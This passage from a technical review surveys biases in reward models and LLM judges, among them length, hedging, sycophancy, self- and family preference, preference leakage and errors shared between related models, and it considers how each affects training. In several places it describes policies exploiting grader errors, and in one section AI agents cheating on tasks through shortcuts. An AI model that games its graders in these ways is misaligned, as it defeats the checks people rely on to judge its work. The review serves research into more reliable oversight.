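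Some evidence suggests that a grader's weaknesses in such an audit carry over to policies trained against it. Liu and colleagues compared policies trained against four reward models that differed in their preference data. When a reward model did better on the chat prompts with a more elaborate wrong answer, its policy's benchmark scores depended less on style. Across math, code and safety tasks, reward models' RM-Bench results and policies' performance had a correlation of 0.55. With so few reward models, this correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

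Graders also respond to how confident an answer sounds. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some short answers to test questions. Ideally, a reward model that can identify the correct answer would rank a direct correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. Hedging the correct answer reduced accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for the DeBERTa model to 30.6 points for the smallest Skywork model.

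Hedging rarely helped wrong answers either. On math questions, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer only 0.7 percent of the time. A policy would therefore lose reward for expressing uncertainty, whether its answer is right or wrong. If the developers want the policy to express real uncertainty, nearly every question it is uncertain about would be a divergent episode with this grader.

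The effect is probably smaller for longer answers. Fein and colleagues used one-sentence answers, which gave the reward model little to judge besides the hedge. Zhou and colleagues tested the same Skywork model on fuller answers that differed in quality, and an assertive tone overturned only 6.3 percent of its correct verdicts.

To test for *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, Fein and colleagues added a user's suggested answer to the prompt. They used only questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion. When the suggested answer was wrong, the reward models favored that answer in 24 percent (Skywork-Qwen-8B) to 63 percent (the DeBERTa model) of cases. AllenAI-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, reached 58 percent. Unlike length bias, this bias needs a particular kind of prompt, so its effect on training depends on how often users state mistaken beliefs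 in the training data.

### Graders compared with people

People may also like lists and detail, so a grader that prefers them isn't necessarily wrong. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore had people judge the same edited pairs as the graders. They studied length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 pairs per feature and three people judging each pair. The graders were four reward models and three LLM judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

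The models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4 percent of cases. The reward models conflicted with people least on lists, at about 15 percent, because people also liked lists. On jargon and vagueness, they conflicted more than 50 percent of the time. LLM judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about half the time for people. The reward models were much closer to people on sycophancy, so the two kinds of AI grader can't substitute for each other on this feature.

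The study also found that the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices. People slightly disliked these features when little else differed between the answers, while the reward model clearly favored answers that had them.

This could happen if the reward models learned from their training data to use lists or jargon as shortcuts. In that data, when only one of two answers contained a list, that answer was chosen 65.5 percent of the time. The equivalent figure for jargon was 54.4 percent.

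The 39.4 percent is not an error rate, because three people can disagree about which of two similar answers is better, and the majority can be wrong. But random disagreement among people would not explain why the reward model's preferences and people's point in opposite directions.

### What happens when developers remove a bias

Fein and colleagues tried to remove each bias from trained reward models with a simple linear correction. Before a reward model outputs its score, it represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers. To find a direction that represents a feature such as verbosity, the researchers averaged these lists over answers with the feature and subtracted the average over answers without it. They then removed the part of each representation that lay along this direction, and the reward model computed its score from the rest.

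The correction worked well for length and hedging. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy with verbose correct solutions rose from 56.2 to 75.5 percent, while its accuracy with concise ones barely changed. The DeBERTa model's apparent skill with verbose solutions fell to about chance. The average penalty for hedging fell from 22.6 points to roughly zero. With several corrections applied at once, average accuracy on the general benchmark RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1 to 69.3 percent.

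On math questions, the correction reduced the DeBERTa model's variation across answer positions from 27.7 points to 4.3, but it had no effect on Skywork-Llama-8B.

The correction worked poorly for sycophancy. On one set of tasks, it reduced Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with mistaken users from 36.5 to 16.0 percent. But on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, the correction also reduced its acceptance of a user's correct suggestion from 57.0 to 16.8 percent. On math questions, AllenAI-Llama-8B agreed with mistaken users more often after the correction. A user's suggestion can be useful evidence, and the reward models apparently represent useful and harmful agreement similarly. A preference for the styles of particular language models also seems too complex for a linear correction.

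A correction that does well in an audit may make little difference to the answers a policy actually writes. Fein and colleagues had reward models choose the best of 64 sampled solutions to each math problem. Among these solutions, the correlation between length and reward was only 0.076 in absolute value before the correction and 0.007 after it. The accuracy of the chosen solutions rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. The bias had been large on deliberately verbose solutions, but it had little influence on the choice among ordinary samples.

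Removing one bias can also make another more harmful. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama policy against Skywork-Llama-8B and subtracted 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the policy also expressed more confidence and gave fewer correct answers to open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Without the penalty, the policy's confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels.

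This is the same reward model that lost 27 points of accuracy when the correct answer was hedged. An audit would have revealed that bias from the start, yet training without the length penalty did not make the policy overconfident. The penalty changed which answers earned the most reward, and because hedges add tokens, it may have further favored answers without them.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that an auditor cannot use a score calculated only on a fixed set of answers to tell a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or lowers true quality. This holds even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer in the set, because a policy optimized against the corrected grader will write a different mix of answers. They reviewed 30 published methods for reducing bias in preference learning and found that none had enough reported evidence to rule out such side effects.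 They propose optimizing at least two policies against the corrected grader, by training or by choosing the best of many samples, and then measuring correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting answers.

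## Audits of self-preference and family preference

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. How often a judge picks its own answers doesn't measure this, because those answers may be better. To tell which choices were justified, an auditor needs a gold label, an independent verdict on which answer is better.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used human votes from Chatbot Arena as gold labels. They had GPT-4 judge pairs in which it had written one of the answers. GPT-4 picked its own answer in 90 percent of these pairs and people picked it in 88 percent, so the judge looks almost fair. Splitting the pairs by the human vote gives a different picture:

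| Answer that people preferred | Pairs | GPT-4 picked its own | GPT-4 picked the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's | 1,960 | 1,852 (94%) | 108 (6%) |
| The other model's | 278 | 160 (58%) | 118 (42%) |

When people preferred the other model's answer, GPT-4 still picked its own more often than not.

Even the 58 percent may overstate the bias, because people make mistakes too. Suppose a judge's answers really are better in 90 of 100 pairs, and people mislabel one pair in ten. People then prefer the other answer in 18 pairs, but they are wrong about 9 of them. A judge that never erred would pick its own answer in those 9 pairs, so it would seem to favor itself unfairly in half of the 18.

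Tasks with checkable answers avoid this problem. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used math problems, factual questions and programming tasks. Eleven judges each compared their own answers with those of seven other models. On math problems where only one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right about 97 percent of the times it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86 percent of the time. Both figures can be high because its own answer was usually the correct one. Stronger models graded more accurately overall, but they tended to choose their own answers more often when those answers were wrong.

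A judge that can't solve a problem might also prefer a wrong answer from another model. To control for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took each question a judge had got wrong and also had it compare the better answer with a wrong or inferior answer from another model. They count only the extra support for the judge's own bad answer as self-preference. On math problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54 percent of being better, compared with 34 percent for other models' wrong answers. The difference is 20 percentage points of self-preference, though it comes from only 20 problems. Llama-3.1-8B showed no self-preference after this control.

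Across four replicated experiments, only 10.4 percent of the self-preference that the original methods measured exceeded the control. About half of the individual results stayed statistically significant, and more of the effect tended to remain in larger models.

The other 90 percent is still a problem for training. If a judge prefers a policy's wrong answer to a correct one, the policy gets the reward whether the judge favored it or simply couldn't grade the question. The control shows only that most of these errors don't depend on who wrote the answer. It doesn't show whether related models tend to make the same mistakes.

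### Recognition and predictability

A judge might favor its own answers because it recognizes them. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested this idea on summaries of news articles. Without special training, GPT-4 could distinguish its own summaries from those of people and two other models 73.5 percent of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries. Versions that recognized their own summaries better also preferred them more strongly.

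They point out that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. To check whether fine-tuning alone could produce the pattern, they trained versions on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the length of two summaries, and found that these fell along the same line. They also swapped the labels identifying the source of each summary. On one dataset, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred whichever summary was labeled with their own name. On the other dataset, and for Llama 2 on both, swapping the labels made no clear difference.

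The original study had no gold labels. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated it with GPT-5 deciding which summary was better, the effect reversed. GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less support than it gave other models' inferior summaries. Self-recognition may still influence judges, but these summaries are no longer good evidence that it makes judges unfair.

The other main explanation is that judges favor text they find predictable. *Perplexity* measures how surprising a text is to a model, and a model usually assigns low perplexity to its own text. Wataoka and colleagues found that most of the six open models they analyzed favored answers with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people. For most of the judges, it made little difference whether they had written the answer themselves. The researchers could not compute perplexity for GPT-4, which had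 shown the strongest self-preference.

Self-preference based on recognition would benefit only answers that the judge identifies, rightly or wrongly, as its own. If the judge instead prefers predictable text, any model that writes in a similar way would also benefit, including a policy from the same family.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied authorship separately from writing style in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten recent models each chose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, 30 times each, and then scored the selections on a seven-point scale. No selection contained any model's own wording, but a simple classifier could still identify the model behind a selection half the time, compared with 10 percent by chance.

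Several judges gave their own selections higher average scores, by as much as 1.09 points for Kimi K2.6. But nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, a 0.18-point advantage remained. This advantage fell to zero when they excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores.

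The judges were then told, sometimes falsely, that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The same selections scored about 0.4 points higher when labeled as the judge's own than when labeled as another model's. The true author made no difference. Compared with unlabeled selections, those labeled as the judge's own scored higher and those labeled as another model's scored lower.

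These judges' verdicts changed when they were told who the author was, but there was no sign that they identified the author on their own. A training pipeline would normally not tell the judge, so this bias matters mainly if the prompt or the answer reveals the author. The experiment doesn't rule out a preference for predictable text, because removing the models' own wording also removed most of the difference in predictability between their texts.

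### Recent audits with fixed answers or known errors

The newest models also show self-preference on ordinary text. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from four developers answer 620 questions that doctors had asked at work. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written each one. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, and all eight showed this bias. The gap was about half as large for simulated consultations with patients.

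Comparing the ranks that different judges give the same answer keeps good writing from being mistaken for self-preference. But the other judges' ranks aren't gold labels. A judge with unusual standards would rank its own answers higher than others do if it wrote to those standards, which might be better or worse than theirs. Revealing the models' names slightly weakened self-preference, by 0.09 places. This seems to conflict with the experiment on labels, but a model may associate itself less readily with a product name than with the words "your own".

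In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used criteria that a program could check, such as whether code passes a particular test. They measured each judge's false-positive rate, which is how often it marked a failed criterion as met, and divided the rate for its own outputs by the rate for outputs from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On code, the ratio was significantly above 1 for most of the twelve judges. It was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6 for GPT-OSS-120b and 20 for GPT-5.

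The figure for GPT-5 is less alarming than it looks. GPT-5's verdicts on code were 97 percent accurate overall, so it must rarely have passed other models' failures, and dividing by that small number produces a large ratio. The failures in its own code may also have been harder to spot than those in weaker models' code, although Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty and judge quality.

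The same judges did much better on simple instructions, such as avoiding commas. Eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but none exceeded 1.5 and only two differed significantly from 1. On medical conversations, where a panel of judges supplied the reference verdicts, GPT-5's ratio was 1.54. Llama 4 Maverick's was 0.71, meaning it judged its own outputs more harshly than those of other models.

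A capable judge can still be biased toward its own answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other models had scored almost equally. They compared how often each judge picked its own answer with a baseline that left out its answers. Several models that were good at telling strong answers from weak ones still favored their own. Having judges compare answers on one dimension at a time reduced the bias by 31.5 percent on average.

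### Preference for relatives

A policy in training is rarely the same model as its judge, so family preference is often more relevant than self-preference. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of open models compare answers from the same four families. Every judge saw every pair in both orders, for 9,312 judgments in total, and no judge graded its own output.

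The obvious way to measure family preference is to ask whether a judge gives its relatives more support than it gives other models. By that measure, the Qwen judge had a strong preference of 16 points and the Yi judge had none. But Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's the worst, so the measure mostly reflects quality. Awuni and colleagues instead compared how much support the same family's answers got from different judges:

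| Family of the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

Weak answers from other models in its family had hidden the Yi judge's preference. The average difference was 6.7 points (differences were calculated from unrounded figures), and adjusting for human verdicts on a subset of the pairs didn't reduce the effect. The true preference could be larger, because the judges changed their verdict on 55 percent of pairs when the answers were reordered, and the researchers counted these as ties.

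This study also supports the explanation that judges prefer text they find predictable. Judges assigned about twice as much probability per token to answers from their own family as to answers from other families. When Awuni and colleagues added this probability to their statistical model, the effect of belonging to the same family shrank by 61 percent. They don't claim that predictability causes 61 percent of the preference, since something else could make an answer both predictable and appealing to the judge. The study covers only open models from a few years ago and open-ended prompts in English.

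Similar patterns appear among models that describe images. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026), all twelve models favored their own captions, even after the researchers adjusted for caption quality and judge severity. Some also favored captions from related models. The researchers suspect this is because the models share components and were trained to follow instructions on overlapping data.

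### Preference for models trained on the judge's text

Two models from different developers can also be related through synthetic data. Developers often fine-tune a smaller "student" model on answers written by a stronger one. If the stronger model or a related model later acts as judge, it may favor the student because the student has learned its style. This effect takes its name from *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025).

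One study trained copies of the same pretrained model, each on 30,000 answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B, then had the three teachers judge the students against one another. Its score is the percentage by which a teacher's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of two teachers' win rates for that student. If one teacher gives its own student a 62 percent win rate and the other gives that student 38 percent, the average is 50 percent and the score is 24 percent.

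With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6 percent for GPT-4o and Gemini but −0.1 percent for GPT-4o and Llama. With a Qwen student, the score for GPT-4o and Llama was again close to zero, at 1.7 percent. These two teachers may write so similarly that neither can favor its own student over the other's.

The effect weakened as the relationship became more distant:

| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Score |
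|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer was itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series (for example, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) | 8.9% |
| Same developer, older series (for example, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) | 2.8% |

For a judge, two models from one developer may therefore have less in common than a model and its student from another company. But these figures all come from GPT and Gemini teachers with Mistral students, and the judges in the last two rows differ in ability as well as in relationship. The score also shows that two judges disagree, but not which one is wrong.

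Recognition doesn't seem to explain preference leakage. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their own students' answers, the judges were right at most about 53 percent of the time. A small classifier trained for the task could tell the three students apart 82 percent of the time, so the answers did contain traces of the teacher. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the preference leakage score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. Removing their formatting reduced it to 9.8 percent.

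The score also depends on how the student learns. The researchers trained some students to imitate a teacher's answers and others on the teacher's choices between pairs of answers, using direct preference optimization. For the students trained on choices, the score was only 5.2 percent. A policy that learns from a judge's preferences may therefore pick up much less of the judge's style than one that imitates its answers, at least over a single round of training on fixed data.

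### Style preferences in reward models

Reward models don't write answers, so they can't have self-preference in the strict sense, but they can favor text that resembles a particular model's. Fein and colleagues took 4,800 answers by 24 language models and calculated how predictable each answer was to one model compared with a panel of others. They correlated this relative predictability with the scores from their five reward models, repeating the calculation for ten language models.

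The average correlation was weak, about 0.1 in absolute value, but for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4. Based on the squared correlations, style would account for roughly 1 percent of the variation in how the reward model ranks answers on average, and 4 to 16 percent in the strongest cases. Some correlations were negative, meaning the reward model penalized a style.

The calculation doesn't control for quality, so a reward model could favor answers typical of some model because that model writes well. Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models' preference for text in a familiar style, including the policy's, might partly explain why Malik and colleagues earlier found that policies improve more with reward models of the same lineage.

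### A test that found no family preference

*BAITBENCH*, by Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), measures how often AI agents cheat on machine-learning tasks. Each task contains a shortcut that raises the agent's public score but fails on hidden data. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged whether each of seven agents, some of them Claude or GPT models, had cheated. To check whether the judges were lenient toward their own families, the researchers compared the two judges' verdicts on those families, after allowing for how much the judges differed on agents unrelated to either. The estimated effects were −0.82 points for the Claude judge and +2.51 points for the GPT judge, and both intervals included zero.

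GLM-5.2, which was unrelated to any of the agents, also judged all the runs. It found cheating in 59.5 percent of the runs, compared with an average of 57.1 percent for the original judges, and agreed with each original judge on more than 93 percent of them.

The test could have missed a preference of two or three points, since an estimate of 2.51 was not distinguishable from zero, but it does make a large bias unlikely in this setting. The judges had strong evidence in the agent's code, its logs and its scores on the hidden data, so they had less reason to be swayed by style. Li and colleagues likewise found the least preference leakage on questions with definite answers, such as math. However, several judges were far too lenient with their own failures when grading code, so a factual question doesn't guarantee an impartial verdict.

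### When every answer comes from one policy

Nearly all of these audits compare answers from different models. If a judge gives every answer from its own model family the same bonus, the bonus cancels out when an algorithm such as GRPO compares only one policy's answers. But it matters when answers from several models compete, as they do in UltraFeedback, a collection of AI-graded answers that developers use for preference training. A biased judge would then label too many of its own family's answers as better, and a policy trained on those labels would learn to write more like that family's models.

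Even when every answer comes from the same policy, a judge can favor the ones it finds more familiar. Awuni and colleagues' statistical model gives a rough idea of the effect's size. An answer whose predictability relative to its rival was one standard deviation above average had about 15 percent better odds of winning. At those odds, the more familiar answer would win an otherwise even contest 54 percent of the time. Their standard deviation comes from comparisons between families, and answers from a single policy probably differ less.

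Even a small preference could add up over many updates, and shared origin would affect its direction. A related judge is probably most familiar with text that the policy already writes often, so it would favor the policy's most typical answers over its unusual ones. If an unusual answer was only slightly better, this preference would make the episode divergent. An unrelated judge may prefer familiar text just as strongly, but the policy would write that text less often at first, so training would have fewer chances to reinforce it.

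## Whether related models make the same mistakes

A judge that shares the policy's mistakes can do more damage than one that only prefers its style. Measuring how often related models share mistakes takes care, because accurate models usually give the same answer when both are right.

### Measuring shared error

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4 questions, and they pick the same wrong option about a third of the time. Now suppose that their errors overlap, so that both are wrong on 12 questions and pick the same wrong option on 9 of those:

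| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 72 |
| Only one right | 32 | 16 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 2.7 | 3 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 1.3 | 9 |
| Same answer overall | 65% | 81% |
| Same answer when both are wrong | 33% | 75% |

Overall agreement is a poor measure of shared error because models also agree when both are right. Two models that are each 90 percent accurate, with independent errors, would both be right 81 percent of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks only at questions that both models get wrong and counts how often their wrong answers match.

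Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, keep all the questions but subtract the agreement expected by chance. They call their measure *chance adjusted probabilistic agreement* (CAPA):

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 for right answers plus 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 for wrong ones, or 0.653. The independent pair has a CAPA of 0, and the overlapping pair has a CAPA of (0.81 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.45. The full version of CAPA uses the probability each model assigns to every option, not just the model's top choice.

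The same models can score high on one measure and low on the other. If both models were wrong on only 4 questions but gave the same wrong answer to 3 of them, their answers would still match on 75 percent of shared failures, but their CAPA would be only 0.05.

Both measures also use a baseline in which a model that errs is equally likely to pick any wrong option. Real questions often have one especially tempting wrong option, so even unrelated models can score well above chance. Comparing related and unrelated pairs on the same questions is a better way to measure how much a shared origin adds to the overlap in their mistakes.

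To see how shared errors would affect training, suppose one model in the example is the policy and the other is a reference-free judge that solves each question and accepts only answers that match its own. The judge accepts about 7 percent of the policy's wrong answers if the two models' errors are independent, and 45 percent if they overlap. The judge is wrong on 20 questions in both cases, so the number of divergent episodes is the same for any policy able to write both the correct answer and the judge's. But overlap increases exposure, because the policy already tends to write the wrong answers that the judge accepts.

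Overlap also has a benefit, because the judge accepts 90 percent of the policy's correct answers when its errors overlap with the policy's, compared with 80 percent when the errors are independent.

### The effect of a shared developer or family

Kim and colleagues compared the published answers of 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42 percent of the time on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 60 percent on Helm. If models chose randomly among the wrong options, they would agree 13 and 33 percent of the time, respectively.

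A regression separated the effect of shared origin from that of accuracy. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. On Helm, where the researchers lacked consistent information about architecture, sharing a developer raised it by only 2.2 points. These effects are small compared with the agreement that unrelated models already show.

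In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. They showed each model the same true and false claims and used a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, to infer whether the model treated each claim as true. For every pair of models, they calculated the correlation between the two probes' errors on false claims.

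With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. With another, it was 0.42 within families and 0.35 across them. The correlation across families was therefore 72 to 83 percent as large as the correlation within them. When the two models were similar in size, the difference was no longer statistically significant, though this comparison included only 72 combinations of model pair and dataset.

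For oversight, what matters is how often both models accept the same false claim. If they wrongly accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and their errors correlate at ρ, then:

share both accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20 percent of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both accept 9.8 percent of false claims. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family, which lowers the correlation to 0.26, reduces this to 8.2 percent. A checker from the same family that accepts only 15 percent of false claims would achieve about the same reduction.

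The benefit of changing families was even smaller. With the first probe, both models accepted 9.8 percent of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9 percent in cross-family pairs. With the second, the figures were 8.4 and 8.9 percent, so cross-family pairs did slightly worse. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so family is a weak guide to choosing a checker.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models estimate numerical quantities. Their average errors on each question correlated at about 0.65 by measures that limit the influence of extreme values, and pairs from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than other pairs. Across four datasets, single estimates from the same model correlated at 0.73 to 0.91, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 for single estimates from different models.

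Models can also make nearly the same mistakes without belonging to the same known family. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

Similarity in how models write may be more informative. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected answers to open-ended prompts from 38 models by 20 providers. They measured how much better two models' answers compress together than apart, since answers that share more structure compress better together, and adjusted for length and the mix of characters. They then tested whether this similarity predicted shared wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks. To estimate how often two models would share a wrong answer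 by chance, they used the other models' wrong answers, which accounts for wrong options that many models choose.

Pairs of models that wrote less alike shared fewer wrong answers, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average correlation between difference in style and shared errors was modest, at −0.22, and weakened to between −0.11 and −0.13 when they used stronger models to measure similarity of meaning. This suggests that judges that write like a policy are also somewhat more likely to share its mistakes.

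### More capable models

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with models from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar errors. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and harder questions did not explain much of it.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models share more wrong answers. In their regression, two Helm models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average give the same wrong answer 13.5 percentage points more often than two of average accuracy, which is about six times the effect of having the same developer. On Hugging Face, the increase was 5 points, less than the effect of having the same developer.

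Flawed benchmark questions may account for part of the trend. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer appear to share an error, and such questions make up a larger fraction of an accurate model's apparent mistakes. Accurate models also make fewer mistakes, so a policy trained against a more accurate judge could encounter fewer errors overall, even if it shared a larger fraction of them.

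Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier and mostly multiple-choice questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all failed six of 46 difficult science questions. GPT-4.1 and the Claude models also consistently gave some of the same wrong answers when asked repeatedly, but the sample was too small to show that this happened more often than it would by chance.

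### Judges that share a model's errors

To see whether similarity affects grading, Goel and colleagues gave 39 models 8,707 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. They calculated CAPA from the multiple-choice answers and had nine judges grade the open-ended answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67 percent of those by Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version, with 51 percent right compared with 41 percent for the small Qwen model.

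Every judge gave higher scores to models whose errors were more like its own. The correlation between similarity and score, adjusted for the graded model's accuracy, ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. This doesn't prove that shared errors caused the higher scores. Goel and colleagues point out that a causal test would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable.

Kim and colleagues ran a simpler simulation in which one model acted as the judge and its answers served as the answer key for all the others. This inflated the measured accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own developer, because the key counted shared mistakes as correct. It also underrated models more accurate than the judge, since they lost credit for correct answers to questions the judge got wrong. The simulated judge accepts only its own answer. A judge that reads the policy's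 reasoning might notice some of its own mistakes, or accept wrong answers that it would not have given.

### Reward models that share a pretrained base

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, isolated the effect of pretraining more cleanly. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, which determined each version's initial parameters and which part of a common text collection it saw. They then fine-tuned each version five times on the same preference data, again varying only the seed. For each task and size, this produced 25 reward models with about equal accuracy on ordinary test data.

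Next, one reward model chose the best of 64 summaries of a Reddit post, and the others scored its choice. With the largest models, which had three billion parameters, the average scores were:

| Reward model giving the score | Average score of the chosen summary |
|---|---|
| The one that chose it | 2.88 |
| Others from the same pretrained model | 2.63 |
| Those from different pretrained models | 2.35 |

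An average summary scored 0.67. The reward model that made the choice rated the chosen summary 0.53 points higher than models with a different pretrained base did. Models with the same base rated it 0.28 points higher than those models did, which is 53 percent of the gap. At the smaller sizes, the share was 71 to 73 percent. On a dialogue task, the share fell from 64 percent for the smallest models to 41 percent for the largest.

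Since all 25 models had the same architecture and preference data, the 0.28-point gap between models with the same base and models with different bases comes from pretraining. The other 0.25 points come from differences in fine-tuning. A reward model from another family might differ more. But even the models with different bases can't measure true quality, because they may all overrate the same summary. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that graders' scores alone cannot reveal such an error. If every grader gives an answer one undeserved point, the scores are the same as if the answer were one point better, so detecting the error requires outside evidence of quality.

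Eisenstein and colleagues found errors of this kind in reward models. In the dialogue data, about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists, but a policy trained against the average of five reward models with different pretrained bases wrote lists about half the time. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* also reports such errors in LLM judges. When all nine judges were wrong, about half of their errors came from overusing the label "contradiction", which was correct for only 16.5 percent of items.

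No one appears to have published a repeat of the pretraining-seed experiment on current models. A close repeat would be expensive because it requires pretraining the same model several times. The original numbers may not apply to much larger models, since shared overrating declined between the smallest and largest T5 models.

### Inherited value biases

More recent work shows that a pretrained base can give a reward model particular preferences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma. They had each model score every *token*, or unit of text, in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had built reward models on both bases with the same preference data. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants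 of "Love", and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom".

For questions about good things, Llama reward models ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma reward models did, while the Gemma models ranked words about relationships higher. These rankings reversed for questions about the worst thing. The pattern held across 54 versions of the prompt.

To trace the source, Christian and colleagues examined the language models that developers turn into such reward models. They compared the probabilities that a small Llama model and a small Gemma model assigned to the same words as answers. The same difference appeared in both the instruction-tuned versions and the versions with only pretraining.

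The researchers also trained their own reward models on both bases with identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early in training but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through, before it closed. In runs with different amounts of data, the gap largely disappeared only with roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on Qwen, which favored relationship words even more than Gemma did, still differed from both others after that much training.

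A gap also remained between existing Llama and Gemma reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and it may have preserved the base model's preferences too.

The result shows how a shared base could raise both parts of exposure, because a policy built on Llama is already more likely to write the words that a Llama reward model overrates. But preferring "Freedom" to "Love" isn't a mistake, and one-word answers are far from ordinary chatbot use. Christian and colleagues also didn't train policies against their reward models, so they didn't test whether a shared base matters in practice.

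### Fixed answers and trained policies

Most of this evidence comes from fixed questions, claims or outputs. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may correlate more when one model checks text that the other wrote, but they did not test this. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, and the larger models improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. But the labels were fixed in advance, so the larger models could not search for answers that the smaller ones would overrate.

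Eisenstein and colleagues' policies could search in this way, and they exploited errors that all the reward models shared. The experiment varied how the reward models were related to one another but not to the policy, so it doesn't show whether a policy finds a grader's errors sooner when the two share a pretrained base, or whether an unrelated policy would eventually exploit the same errors.

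## Optimization against learned reward models

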